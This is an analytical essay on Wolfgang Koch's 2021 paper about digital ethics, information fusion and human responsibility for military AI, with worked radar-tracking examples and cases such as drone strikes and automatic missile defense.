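# Wolfgang Koch's paper on digital ethics for AI and information fusion in defense

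## The paper, its author and its philosophical premises

"On Digital Ethics for Artificial Intelligence and Information Fusion in the Defense Domain" is a paper by the German physicist Wolfgang Koch on how to build military software that people can control and answer for. It appeared in July 2021 in the magazine of the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society. This software turns radar echoes, camera images and written reports into a picture of what is happening in a battle, then carries out a commander's decision by steering sensors, vehicles or weapons. Koch thinks such software can help soldiers act well, but that only a person can ever be responsible for the act. He bases the second claim on an account of human nature that comes largely from Aristotle and Catholic thought. Many of the engineers and officers he is writing for will not share that account, so it matters how much of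 the engineering depends on it.

### Author and publication

Koch came to ethics from sensor engineering. According to the University of Bonn's *Professional Carrer* page, he was born in Nuremberg in 1962, studied physics and mathematics in Aachen, and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics there in 1990. He heads the department for sensor data and information fusion at Fraunhofer FKIE, a research institute near Bonn and the German defense ministry's main consultant in this field. According to a biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, he is also the institute's chief scientist, teaches computer science as a professor at Bonn, and co-chairs a working group on responsible technology for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European network of fighters and drones.

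Koch's shorter 2020 conference paper, *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, contains most of the same engineering argument, often word for word. He seems to have worked on the two texts at the same time, since the magazine received the longer manuscript on March 5, 2020, and the conference paper lists March 12 as the access date for its web references.

The IEEE AESS magazine accepted the long version in November 2020, after a revision in September. Koch was still adding to the paper late in that revision. It opens and closes with a passage from a speech that General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave four days before the date of the revised manuscript.

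Koch's paper came out in an IEEE AESS special issue on AI for data fusion, and he was one of the issue's three guest editors. Koch thanks two anonymous reviewers for their suggestions. Another guest editor, the consultant Chee-Yee Chong, handled the review, but he was a close colleague of Koch's and co-wrote another article in the issue with him and others. The guest editorial places Koch's paper among the "less technical articles", beside an essay on data and democracy by the writer and software entrepreneur Yvonne Hofstetter.

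Koch wanted to reach an international public. According to his acknowledgments, the idea came up over dinner at the US embassy in Germany, where Colonel Jill Long, the American air attaché, had invited him to talk about "Cyber Challenges and Digital Ethics". He cites two of Long's writings and refers to the Gettysburg Address and the Declaration of Independence alongside the German constitution.

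### From sensor data to command

Information fusion combines data from several sensors and reports with background knowledge into one estimate of what is going on. Animals do this all the time with sight, smell and memory. The IEEE AESS paper describes the military version as a cycle. Algorithms first process raw signals and observers' messages, then combine the results with context, such as the terrain or an aircraft's flight plan. This produces a situation picture, which shows objects, how they relate to one another, and how much each matters to the mission. An officer uses the picture to understand the situation and make a decision. Other algorithms then translate the decision, partly or fully automatically, into sequences of commands for sensors, vehicles and "effectors", the military word for weapons and other means of acting on an opponent. The next decision is based on an assessment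 of the effect.

Koch calls the tools in the first half of the cycle cognitive assistance, because they help a mind to perceive, and the tools in the second half volitive assistance, because they carry out what a will has decided. He sets a standard for each. A situation picture is true if it matches the situation, a definition of truth he takes from Thomas Aquinas. It should also have what he calls "ergonomic truth", which means that it fits the tasks, role and abilities of the person looking at it. (A display can be correct in every symbol and still be useless to an exhausted officer at four in the morning.)

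Koch applies Aristotle's four kinds of cause to volitive assistance. The intended effect is the final cause, the algorithm that brings it about is the efficient cause, the available equipment is the material cause, and the rules that govern the action are the formal cause. Koch ties the final cause closely to the formal one. A commander may therefore pursue a military end only within the rules of engagement, which are the mission's binding orders on when and how to use force, and engineers have to build those rules into the system.

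Koch deliberately leaves "AI" undefined. In the IEEE AESS paper the word covers deep learning and "a whole world of algorithms", including Bayesian methods, which start from an explicit statistical model and revise their probabilities as data come in. He is easy to misread because much of what he credits to AI comes from such statistical models, and he is much more wary of neural networks. He dislikes the word "autonomy" and follows the German armed forces in saying partial or full automation, since he finds it absurd to describe a machine's output as a decision of will.

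### The argument for personal responsibility

Koch argues in running prose and long quotations. Set out as steps, which he does not do himself, the argument of the IEEE AESS paper goes like this:

1. An artificial thing has its purpose in the person who made it or uses it, while a natural thing carries its purpose within itself. Koch takes this from Aristotle, in the reading of the German philosopher Robert Spaemann (1927–2018). A tracking program is for something only because an engineer or an officer wants something.
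2. Persons are natural beings with a mind and a will, and assistance systems are artificial things. However well such a system performs, it does not consciously perceive or will anything.
3. Technical knowledge is power, as Francis Bacon wrote, but it does not tell anyone what the power is for. It needs knowledge of human nature beside it. Koch's authority is the speech that Pope Benedict XVI gave to the German parliament in 2011, in which Benedict spoke of an "ecology of man": human beings did not create themselves, and they have a nature that they must respect.
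4. The purpose of defense is to protect the Common Good, meaning the conditions of social life in which individuals, families and organizations can fulfil themselves. The wording comes from the Second Vatican Council. Inalienable rights are part of it.
5. Responsibility presupposes freedom, and only persons are free. So only persons can be responsible, and engineers should build military AI in a way that lets them be.

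All five steps rest on what Koch calls the Image of Man, the conception of the human person that an ethics or a legal order assumes. He quotes the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that nothing shapes the law of an age as decisively as this conception. Koch worries that a society that comes to see people as stimulus-response machines will eventually write that view into its laws. This is a causal claim about history, and historical cases would support it better than the quotations he offers.

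Koch settles the questions in the first two steps by definition. He is open about this in the conference paper, where he writes that technical things are "by definition" not entelechies, Aristotle's word for things that have their purpose within themselves. Anyone who believes that the human mind is itself a kind of information processing will reject the definition. Koch describes an aggressive version of that belief as an ideology in which "unbiased" machines ought to replace deficient humans. He does not discuss the milder versions.

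There is also a gap between the second step and the fifth. Aristotle's distinction doesn't rule out that a thing given its purpose from outside could still come to act freely. The conclusion rests instead on the claim that responsibility requires freedom and the fact that a radar tracker has none. That fact is enough for the systems Koch discusses. When a tracking program goes wrong, a court can summon only the people who built, bought or used it.

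The fourth step requires readers to accept more than the others do. Koch traces the Common Good and natural law, the idea that reason can read moral norms off human nature, from the Stoics and Roman law through the Middle Ages and the Enlightenment to the declarations of human rights, and he writes that the result "seems to have universal validity". All his sources for this are Western. A defender of natural law would reasonably answer that where an idea was first written down has no bearing on where it is true, but the universality would still have to be shown. The step does have substance, because on Koch's account a government that follows partisan interests and denies universal rights is no longer acting for the people, and armed forces that serve it are no longer protecting the Common Good.

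### Why the German armed forces

Koch's case study is the Bundeswehr, which West Germany founded in 1955. He chose it because its architects had seen a democracy vote itself into tyranny, had lived through total war, and wanted the new army to make a repeat of either impossible. One of them was Wolf Graf von Baudissin (1907–1993), then a colonel and later a lieutenant general. In 1954 he predicted that science and machinery would bring a "dissolution of spatial boundaries and acceleration of military action". He thought highly mechanized combat would push responsibility down to many lower ranks, so the army had to teach soldiers to recognize that responsibility and to feel the consequences of what they did or failed to do.

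The IEEE AESS paper treats this as an early description of "hyperwar", combat in which automated chains of cause and effect run at machine speed. It also attaches significance to the date, two years before the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave AI its name, but the timing is a coincidence. Baudissin's reasoning applies to software as well as it did to tanks. If events move too fast for headquarters, someone junior will be deciding, and the quality of that person's judgment becomes a military question.

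Baudissin's answer was Innere Führung, roughly "leadership from within", which remains the Bundeswehr's leadership philosophy. It aims to reconcile an army that can fight with the principles of a democratic constitutional state. Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023), in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's “Innere Führung”*, explain what this means for soldiers: they are "citizens in uniform" who may not give or follow orders that violate the constitution, parliament controls the armed forces, and the Bundeswehr draws no tradition from the Wehrmacht of the Nazi period except from the officers who resisted Hitler.

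Koch recommends Innere Führung as a guide for developing ethical competence with AI, but he may be expecting too much precision from it. Hofstetter and Verbovszky interviewed ten Bundeswehr officers about Innere Führung and AI in 2022, and the officers associated the term with a wide variety of values, from adventurousness to Zeitgeist. Hofstetter and Verbovszky note that the sample is not representative. Still, an engineer will have trouble turning a philosophy into requirements if even a handful of serving officers describe it so differently.

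In the IEEE AESS paper, Koch distinguishes three terms to keep the discussion from becoming mere moralizing. Digital ethics is thinking about which decisions are right when people use digital defense technology. Digital ethos is the attitude of the people who decide, at every rank, which Innere Führung is supposed to form. Digital morality consists of concrete guidelines, which Koch wants for research, development and procurement as well as for the battlefield. An officer could know every guideline and still lack the ethos, for instance by approving whatever the screen proposes. Koch regards such blind trust as a refusal to bear responsibility. He expects officers to judge what the algorithms are good and bad at, which he thinks they can learn, but not to be able to program them.

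### Which conclusions need natural law

Koch holds that anyone writing on such a controversial subject "must openly admit the more fundamental positions of the author", because otherwise scientists from different cultures cannot talk to each other honestly. He is open about his philosophy but less open about his interests. The IEEE AESS paper gives his Fraunhofer affiliation and describes the FCAS working group, but does not mention that he co-chairs it. He also admits his philosophical positions more fully than he defends them. His case for natural law consists mostly of quotations from Benedict XVI, the Council and Aquinas, which will persuade readers who already accept those authorities.

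Because Koch discloses his philosophical premises, readers can ask what would be left without them, and his 2020 conference paper comes close to showing this. It has no discussion of the Common Good and no Bundeswehr case study, and it puts the distinction between natural and artificial things in an appendix, yet it contains nearly all the engineering demands. Users must be able to control the system, critical components must be testable and explainable, the display must show what remains unknown, and the rules of engagement must shape the design. The conference paper also includes the demand that a situation picture should let the user experience the consequences of acting, though it doesn't mention Baudissin. The comparison is imperfect because Bacon, the "ecology of man" and the free person already appear in this shorter text. One sentence shows what Koch added later. In 2020 he wrote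 that digital assistance had to rest on an Image of Man "capable of responsible use of technology", and in 2021 he added a reference to man's "nature and his ends".

A reader with no interest in human ends can still derive most of these demands from law, and the rest from accountability. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Koch cites, obliges states to review whether international law prohibits a new weapon. The principles that rules of engagement put into practice include attacking only identified targets, choosing proportionate means, and being able to attribute the act to a person. People cannot fairly be held accountable for what a machine did if they could neither foresee it nor stop it, so accountability requires predictable systems with known limits. It also requires a display that shows which information is uncertain, because an officer who does not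 know which parts of the picture are guesswork has not really made a decision.

The conference paper contains a good example, which Koch left out of the magazine version because he excluded internal security there. Suppose that a railway station has gamma-ray sensors to detect radioactive material for a "dirty" bomb. The sensors register radiation but cannot tell who in the crowd is carrying the source, so cameras have to follow everyone. Koch wants the system to do this without identifying anybody until there is a clear link between a hazard and a suspect. He states the requirement as a symmetry. Let x₁ and x₂ be the positions and velocities of two people, and Z all the sensor data so far. Then

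p(x₁, x₂ | Z) = p(x₂, x₁ | Z).

Swapping the two people leaves the computer's estimate unchanged, so the estimate doesn't show which person is which. The same holds for any reordering of a larger crowd. Koch's project group built an experimental version for research on the security of high-speed trains. An ethical demand has become a property that an inspector could certify. The reason for the demand is privacy, which does not depend on a theory of natural ends.

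Some of Koch's conclusions need more than law to support them. He writes that the military use of uncontrollable technology is "immoral per se", which rules out any exception. A lawyer who considered such a weapon illegal, or a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results) who considered it reckless, might still allow it in a bad enough emergency. Koch also draws on a particular tradition when he suggests that designers take guidance from the four cardinal virtues and that military chaplains help to raise awareness of the right Image of Man, although he points out that the virtues occur under other names in most cultures. He is not quite consistent about favoring one tradition. In the IEEE AESS paper, he warns that people who put responsibility at the center of military action must avoid representing one school of ethics, and a few lines later he rejects consequentialism as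 a moral doctrine because it tends to deny inalienable rights and an objective moral order.

Natural law matters most when the law itself has become criminal. The founders of the Bundeswehr had that situation in mind, and a purely legal account of responsibility has no good answer to it. Ellen Ueberschär offers an alternative to natural law in the FCAS Forum's *Skizze zur theologischen Ethik*, a sketch for the FCAS working group that starts from human dignity. She observes that religious, philosophical and legal systems all over the world recognize dignity in some form, and concludes that any ethical debate about technology can begin there. Her approach requires people to agree on the principle but not on its foundation, which seems better suited to a weapons program that several countries share.

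In a footnote of the IEEE AESS paper, Koch discusses IEEE P7000, a standards project for eliciting ethical values and designing systems around them. Although he respects its intention, he warns that free societies may demand obedience to their laws but not belief in the values behind them, because demanding belief would be a "dictatorship of beliefs". If he is right, an engineer can meet all his requirements while thinking that natural law is a mistake.

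There appear to be no direct published replies to the philosophical argument. The study by Hofstetter and Verbovszky comes closest to an alternative, but it is from Koch's own circle, since he and Hofstetter wrote together on autonomous weapons in 2019. It names the German constitution and international law as the first sources of Innere Führung, then reads Aquinas's concept of the person into the constitution. Its method is taken from the finished version of the IEEE standard that Koch had doubts about. Koch has kept to his premises. In *Who Decides What to Do?*, Koch and Matter (2024) again begin with the distinction between natural and artificial and reserve responsibility for beings capable of freedom, but they give more attention to the soldierly virtues. The practical conclusion has official backing. Under the German defense ministry's AI strategy, as the Bundeswehr (2026) summarizes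 it, people are to keep making the important decisions, with AI systems supporting them.

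## Tracking fighter aircraft by radar: what fusion adds and where it fails

Koch's first example of cognitive assistance is an hour of long-range radar data on two pairs of fighter aircraft practicing air combat. The IEEE AESS paper shows all the echoes in one picture and, beside it, the flight paths that a computer extracted from them. Koch writes that decision makers could get nothing useful out of the echoes alone. The radar had repeatedly missed the aircraft, picked up many things that were not aircraft, and sometimes failed to separate two objects that were close together.

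The pictures illustrate the method but do not test it. Koch gives no error rates, so a reader can't tell how often the program lost an aircraft, reported one that wasn't there, or confused the two aircraft in a pair. He also does not compare the program's results with those of a simpler program or a trained radar operator.

### Keeping several explanations alive

At every radar sweep, the program has to determine which echo belongs to which aircraft. A simple tracker picks the most likely echo, and if that choice is wrong, it looks for the aircraft in the wrong place next time. The program instead uses multiple hypothesis tracking, which the engineer Donald Reid presented in 1978, and keeps several explanations until later data make it possible to choose between them. Koch counts this statistical method as AI. Its model describes how aircraft move, how often the radar misses them, and how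 many false echoes to expect.

A small example with invented numbers, which are not Koch's, shows how this works. Suppose that the radar detects an aircraft on 80% of its sweeps and that there are on average 0.1 false echoes per kilometer. The program predicts the aircraft's position, and the error of the prediction follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 km. Two echoes come in, one 0.5 km from the predicted position and the other 2 km away. Either the near echo is the aircraft, or the far echo is, or the radar missed the aircraft and both echoes are false. In a simplified form of Reid's formula, which Chee-Yee Chong, Shozo Mori and Reid reproduce in a review for the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion (2019), an echo at distance d gets the weight

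w(d) = 0.8 × φ(d) / 0.1,

where φ(d) is the height of the normal curve at d. Dividing by 0.1 gives an echo more weight where false echoes are rare. The near echo gets 2.82 and the far one 0.43. A missed detection gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum turns them into probabilities.

The next sweep shows a single echo. It lies about 2.6 km from where the aircraft should be if the near echo came from it, and about 0.35 km from where it should be if the far echo did. The same formula gives factors of 0.1 and 3 for these two cases. If the radar has missed the aircraft again, the factor is 0.2.

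| Explanation | Weight | Probability | Factor from next sweep | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near echo is the aircraft | 2.82 | 81.7% | 0.1 | 0.28 | 17.4% |
| Far echo is the aircraft | 0.43 | 12.5% | 3 | 1.30 | 80.1% |
| Radar missed the aircraft | 0.20 | 5.8% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.5% |

So the early favorite loses. (The table follows only one continuation of each explanation. A full tracker would also consider, for instance, that the near echo was right and the radar missed the aircraft on the next sweep. This would shrink the far echo's lead but not reverse it.)

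However, the number of possible explanations grows rapidly. With three choices per sweep, a single aircraft produces 59,049 after ten sweeps. Programs therefore drop improbable explanations, merge similar ones, and treat groups of aircraft that are far apart separately. Dropping explanations is risky. In the example, a program that discarded everything below 15% after the first sweep would have lost the explanation that later became the most probable.

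Chong and colleagues write that experience with real data shows the method is unnecessary when matching echoes to targets is easy and doesn't help when matching is too hard. Koch's fighters seem to fall in between, but one successful case can't show how wide that range is.

Aircraft in close formation are especially difficult to track. The standard method assumes that each echo comes from at most one aircraft, which is false when the radar cannot separate two of them. Trackers also tend to wrongly pull the estimated paths of two close aircraft together (coalescence) or push them apart (repulsion). *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023) links repulsion to methods that choose the single most probable explanation, and finds that a newer technique, belief propagation, avoids repulsion and greatly reduces coalescence.

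Koch (2019), in *On indistinguishability and antisymmetry properties in multiple target tracking*, borrowed a remedy from quantum physics. He writes the probability of finding two targets at x₁ and x₂ as the square of a function ψ that changes sign when the targets swap places, so that ψ(x₁, x₂) = −ψ(x₂, x₁). This means ψ(x, x) must equal its own negative, so it is zero, and the tracker rules out two targets in the same place. Koch simulated two road vehicles, one driving 20 meters behind the other. The new tracker kept their positions apart where a conventional symmetric one merged them, and it reacted faster when they separated. He noted that extensive simulations were still needed to measure the benefit.

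### From echoes to a true picture

Koch divides the path from the radar antenna to the officer into five levels of perception. The first is raw signals and observers' messages, and the second is signal and language processing. Officers usually see neither. The third level is individual objects, the fourth is the situation, meaning how the objects relate to one another, and the fifth is the mission, which includes the decision maker and the available resources. Tracking supplies the third level. It can show that two aircraft are flying side by side, but further reasoning is needed to tell whether they are escorting a third or about to attack it.

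Koch defines truth as agreement between the picture and the situation, which also covers what the picture shows about its gaps. After the first sweep in the example, a display with one confident track at the near echo would probably be wrong about the aircraft, judging by the next sweep, and would certainly mislead the officer about how much the radar data had established. If the display also marked the far echo as a serious possibility, the officer would at least know what was in doubt.

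Koch wants officers to see the doubt in a track, but real displays make this hard. According to Chong and colleagues, they usually show only the best hypothesis, and the track jumps whenever a different hypothesis becomes the best. This "hypothesis hopping" is very disconcerting for operators. One remedy is to wait a little and use later data to smooth the path, but a pilot in combat may not have time to wait. Smoothing also calms the picture by removing some of the visible signs of doubt.

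### What neural networks get wrong

Multiple hypothesis tracking is one of the algorithms Koch calls model-based. He contrasts these with data-driven algorithms, above all neural networks, which adjust a huge number of internal values until the output matches the labels people gave to a set of examples. In his view this is only function approximation, and calling it "learning" misleads laypeople. Like their critics, he calls data-driven algorithms "greedy, brittle, and opaque".

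Neural networks need many representative training examples, which most military applications lack. An air force won't have thousands of labeled images of an opponent's new drone. It can enter an aircraft's filed flight plan directly into a model-based tracker, whereas a neural network has to learn such context from its training data.

Koch's evidence for brittleness is a well-known experiment in which a network classified a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence, though a person would see no difference between the original and the altered picture. Koch writes that changing a few pixels is enough. Some attacks do change only a few pixels, but the panda experiment, by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, made tiny changes across the whole image. The wording in Koch's 2020 conference paper, "tiny details in the input", was slightly more accurate.

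Neural networks still have this weakness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests on 1,000 photographs, using image classifiers that their developers had hardened against such attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by no more than 4 steps out of 255. One classifier fell from 75.3% correct answers to 38.8%, and a more robust one from 75.0% to 53.6%. Hardening also makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), even the ten most robust models on each benchmark were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate than the median unhardened model, although the gap has narrowed over the years. The attacks on photographs had digital access to every pixel, whereas an enemy would have to get the disturbance into a radar signal or paint it on a vehicle. The results therefore confirm Koch's point about networks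 but do not measure the danger on a battlefield.

Koch goes too far when he quotes a colleague's remark that data-driven algorithms always provide the "second-best solution only". Nobody has an explicit model that recognizes objects in photographs better than these algorithms do, and Koch concedes in the same passage that for some military tasks the models are missing or too complex to use.

Koch has softened his position on opacity since 2021, when he listed explainability among the "essential prerequisites for critical components". In his essay *Information Fusion for Defence*, Koch (2024) writes that full explainability "seems to be an unfulfillable promise", and that developers can sometimes turn a black box into a "grey box". He may never have meant full explainability. But if a partial explanation is enough, engineers need to know how much must be explained, and he gives no measure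 for that.

### "AI in the Box"

Koch's remedy is to enclose the data-driven parts of a system in model-based reasoning, an approach he calls "AI in the Box". He doesn't describe a design, but such a system could catch some classification errors. For example, if a network classifies an aircraft in a camera image as a helicopter, but the tracker has measured its speed at 900 km/h, the model-based part can reject that classification because no helicopter flies that fast.

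The model-based part of the system is less effective when the network's mistake is plausible. If the network takes a fighter for an airliner at the same height and speed, the motion model won't detect the error. The model-based part also needs an accurate estimate of the network's reliability. The classifier in the 2026 test is right less than half the time during an attack, so a system that assumes it is right three times out of four will give its output far too much weight. Koch acknowledges that how to combine the two kinds of algorithm so that the result is explainable is still an unsolved research problem.

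Some of the failures Koch lists affect the box itself. He writes that all algorithms produce artifacts (objects that do not exist) or have blind spots (where they miss objects that do). Enemies may also take over sensors and feed in false data. A statistical model is only as good as its assumptions about such failures. Suppose that in the example an opponent has jammed the radar so that it detects the aircraft on 30% of sweeps, but the program still assumes 80%. After the first sweep, the program calculates an 81.7% probability that the near echo is the aircraft, when the correct figure is about 55%. It calculates a 5.8% probability that the radar missed the aircraft, when the correct figure is about 36%.

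Koch therefore wants mature systems to detect such deficits themselves and displays to include the "unknowns". In the conference paper he refers to Donald Rumsfeld's distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A tracker can show the known unknowns, which are its competing hypotheses. It cannot show the jamming unless someone has built in a check for it, such as an alarm that goes off when well-established tracks start missing echoes too often.

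### Users who trust the screen

Even a display that shows its uncertainty is of little use to someone who has stopped questioning it. To prevent blind trust, which psychologists call automation bias, Koch demands that AI systems train users to stay alert and teach them how the machine arrived at its proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias, overlooking what a system fails to flag and acting on its wrong advice, which correspond closely to Koch's blind spots and artifacts. It cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI help and corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. A display that shows its uncertainty only in a menu is therefore unlikely to keep users alert.

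Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task. The cadets made a choice, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change it. They relied on the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. This fits Koch's belief that soldiers can learn to judge what such systems are good at. But the cadets were volunteers filling in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

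Two points in their paper complicate Koch's advice. Earlier research found that people over-relied on automation more when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied, so an improved tracker may make its users less watchful. Koch warns only against trusting the machine too much, but trusting it too little can also kill. By their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

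### A requirement that an inspector could check

Koch sums up his engineering demands as technical controllability, which means a system does what its user intends, within known limits. He wants developers to verify that its properties are predictable, that it withstands unknown effects, and that it degrades gradually instead of failing all at once. For critical targeting functions, he also requires meaningful human control, in which people keep real influence over the use of force.

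The privacy rule for the conference paper's dirty-bomb detector is more precise than any of this. It requires the computer's estimate to stay the same when two people are swapped. The swap must also leave the likelihood unchanged, which is how well the sensor data fit the two people's positions and velocities. Sensors that measure only positions meet this condition, unlike those that recognize faces. If the program also starts without labels and assumes that everyone moves according to the same rules, its estimate continues to satisfy the privacy rule over time.

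Koch's article in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion describes the experimental version. Its cameras hung from the ceiling and measured depth, so a crowd looked like a hilly landscape of moving heads. The program could work out who was carrying the source by comparing the radiation readings with people's paths over time.

The rule guarantees that the program's estimate distinguishes people only by where they are and how they move, but this falls short of anonymity. Koch points out that an observer can follow identical billiard balls by watching carefully. Similarly, anyone who learns who stood at a ticket machine at noon can follow that person's path to the platform, unless the crowd was dense enough to mix the paths up. The rule also does not cover the original camera images, which an operator could store and search, or specify how much suspicion justifies an identification. That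 threshold matters for patients who have recently received radioactive medicine, even though the sensors can give some indication that a source is medical.

Still, an inspector can check it, whereas the 2021 paper contains no equation and gives no threshold or test procedure for any of its requirements. Some would be hard to test, because nobody can try out a system's response to unknown effects. A magazine article for a broad readership does not have to supply specifications, and acceptable error rates depend on the mission, but Koch could have made his demand for honest displays just as exact. Explanations to which a tracker assigns a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. The training flight would have been a good opportunity to check this, since the fighters' own navigation data could have shown where they were.

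## A convoy under attack and automatic missile defense: who is responsible

A misleading display is most dangerous when someone is about to fire because of it. In Koch's example, a roadside bomb has stopped a convoy in a town, and the convoy is now under attack. Reconnaissance drones send data to the forward air controller, the soldier who directs air strikes in support of ground troops. Software combines the data into a picture that includes the expected collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). The controller then orders an armed drone to strike the attackers.

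Koch claims that armed drones allow "significantly more reliable target reconnaissance and control" than other weapons, up to the final decision to engage. He gives no figures and doesn't name the other weapons. The claim is somewhat plausible because a drone can watch a house for hours and has no crew on board who might fire early out of fear. But in 2013 Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American Center for Naval Analyses, reported on classified data from Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011, which showed that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. These data are measured evidence against Koch's claim, but they cover only one year of one war, and a convoy's real alternative may be artillery, which could well be less reliable than a drone.

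Operators can also misinterpret good images. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators had followed a car for about eight hours. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication.

Koch warns in the 2021 paper that "precision" is not "perfection", and he has since become more doubtful. In a 2024 interview, Ethics and Armed Forces' *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, he said he had long believed that modern algorithms would make surgical precision possible, until he saw how lethal the transparent battlefield in Ukraine was. He still concluded that acting ethically requires superior technology. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, criticizes a cruder form of this reasoning. A panel she heard at a 2024 AI fair in Washington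 argued that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones, and will of course use them responsibly. This argument assumes that these powers will act responsibly, when it should prove it. Koch at least asks for technical evidence of control, but he supplies none for the convoy.

### Who answers to whom

Koch traces responsibility to the courtroom, where a judge calls on someone to respond. He asks who is responsible, for whom, and to whom. Those responsible include researchers, developers and certifiers as well as soldiers. They are responsible for themselves, their own forces, the society they defend, civilians and enemy combatants, in a forward-looking relationship of care and trust. They are also responsible to authorities that can demand a justification afterward: their conscience, their superiors, the courts and, for Koch, God.

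Koch sees a broad consensus on four points, though he cites no one to support this. Responsibility makes sense only if a person assumes it voluntarily, which requires freedom. People are legally and morally accountable for actions caused by their free will. Responsible people can act well even when rules are missing or contradict each other, so formalizing human action "seems impossible". The will depends on the understanding, so acting well requires knowing what is true.

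The first point is weaker than Koch suggests. International law can hold commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented, even if they never agreed to that responsibility. Koch would probably reply that they accepted it when they took command, but that doesn't work well for conscripts.

Koch does not apply his scheme to the convoy person by person. Suppose the screen shows no civilians in the house the attackers are firing from, but the strike kills a family in the cellar.

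| Person | Decision before the strike | Question afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How to estimate the number of people indoors | Did the program treat people it couldn't see as absent? |
| Certifier | Whether the program is fit for use | Did the tests include houses with cellars? |
| Author of the rules of engagement | How much risk to civilians is acceptable | Did the rules suit fighting in a town? |
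| Commander | Whether to deploy the drones | Had the controller trained with this system? |
| Forward air controller | Whether to fire | Did the screen mark the cellar as unknown, and was there time to check? |

The law judges the controller by the information reasonably available at the time. If the screen showed no sign of uncertainty, the people higher up in the table face the hard questions, and all of them may have good answers. Koch's scheme identifies people who must justify themselves, but it can't guarantee that one of them is to blame.

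The ten officers whom Hofstetter and Verbovszky interviewed took a narrower view, agreeing that only the military leader is responsible for using AI. One said that nobody could trace responsibility back to a developer who had programmed the system five years earlier. In the 2024 interview, Koch said that responsibility lies with whoever "uses, builds and designs" the machine. Koch and Matter likewise extend responsibility from design to consequences. This wider account is fairer, because a controller under fire can't inspect the model behind a casualty estimate. The officers' conditions for accepting responsibility were realistic training, quality standards, and the freedom to decide for themselves whether to use the AI. The last condition fits Koch's idea that people must assume responsibility voluntarily, but he doesn't discuss whether an officer may refuse to use a system.

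### Switching on missile defense

In the convoy case, a person gives the order to fire, but in Koch's second case the defense is fully automatic. He thinks this can be justified against approaching missiles, armed drones or swarms of drones under clearly defined conditions. In the 2024 interview, he describes a frigate attacked by sea skimmers, missiles that fly so low that the ship detects them very late.

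A missile flying 5 meters above the water comes over the horizon of a radar antenna at 20 meters when it is about 28 km away. At 300 meters per second it arrives in a little over 90 seconds, and at 700 meters per second in about 40. The defenders need part of that time to recognize the missile and part for their interceptor to reach it. A person could probably approve one interception of the slower missile, but if five fast ones came at once, there would be time for little more than pressing a button.

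This is why Koch ranks accountable responsibility above having a human "in the loop", who approves each engagement, or "on the loop", who can stop it. He requires an identifiable person who decides freely and can be called to justify the decision. The commander decides by switching the system on, and others decide by choosing its parameters, such as the speeds and directions that count as a threat. Koch calls this meaningful human control "in a broader sense".

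The Luftwaffe's 2016 aviation strategy goes further, requiring that an operator be able to intervene immediately at all times when an aircraft is unmanned. Koch wrote in the 2021 paper that such wording should be reconsidered, and in an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation later that year he called it "misleading". His stated reason is that fully automated weapons on unmanned platforms may be justifiable, even necessary, in some situations. In the 2024 interview, Ansgar Rieks, a former deputy chief of the Luftwaffe, adds that electronic warfare can cut the data link. A drone that loses contact could still comply with the rule by holding its fire and flying home, but an enemy could then easily stop it from firing by jamming the link.

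The downing of a British Tornado in March 2003 supports Koch on the limits of human approval. An American Patriot battery shot down the aircraft as it returned from Iraq, killing its two crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad for the threat from Iraq, that training had neglected false alarms, and that the battery lacked equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. Humans made the final decision to fire, but the earlier decisions about criteria, training and equipment mattered most.

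The same case weakens another of Koch's arguments. He writes that missile defense is purely reactive and therefore doesn't involve a fully automated targeting cycle. But selecting an object as a threat is a targeting decision even in defense, and here the system misidentified a Tornado that was not attacking anyone.

Koch also writes in the Heinrich Böll Foundation essay that Germany and its European partner nations share a basic consensus that a human must make the final decision on armed force. He would probably count switching on the frigate's defenses as that decision. If so, the commander may make the "final" decision hours before a target appears.

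### Does a responsibility gap remain?

Andreas Matthias gave the classic argument against this kind of reassurance in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for a machine if they know how it works and can control it. When a machine changes its behavior by learning, its makers and operators in principle can't predict what it will do, so blaming them is unfair. Society must either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

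Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, the programmer can say that the risk was disclosed or that the machine's choice was unforeseeable. The commander can say that the machine chose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

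This argument largely does not apply to Koch's frigate. If its software follows fixed criteria and testers know its error rates, the commander can foresee what it will fire at. Koch also agrees with Sparrow in part, because he considers the military use of uncontrollable technology immoral in itself. He answers the question of whether machines do what people want by saying that "we have to build them so that they do".

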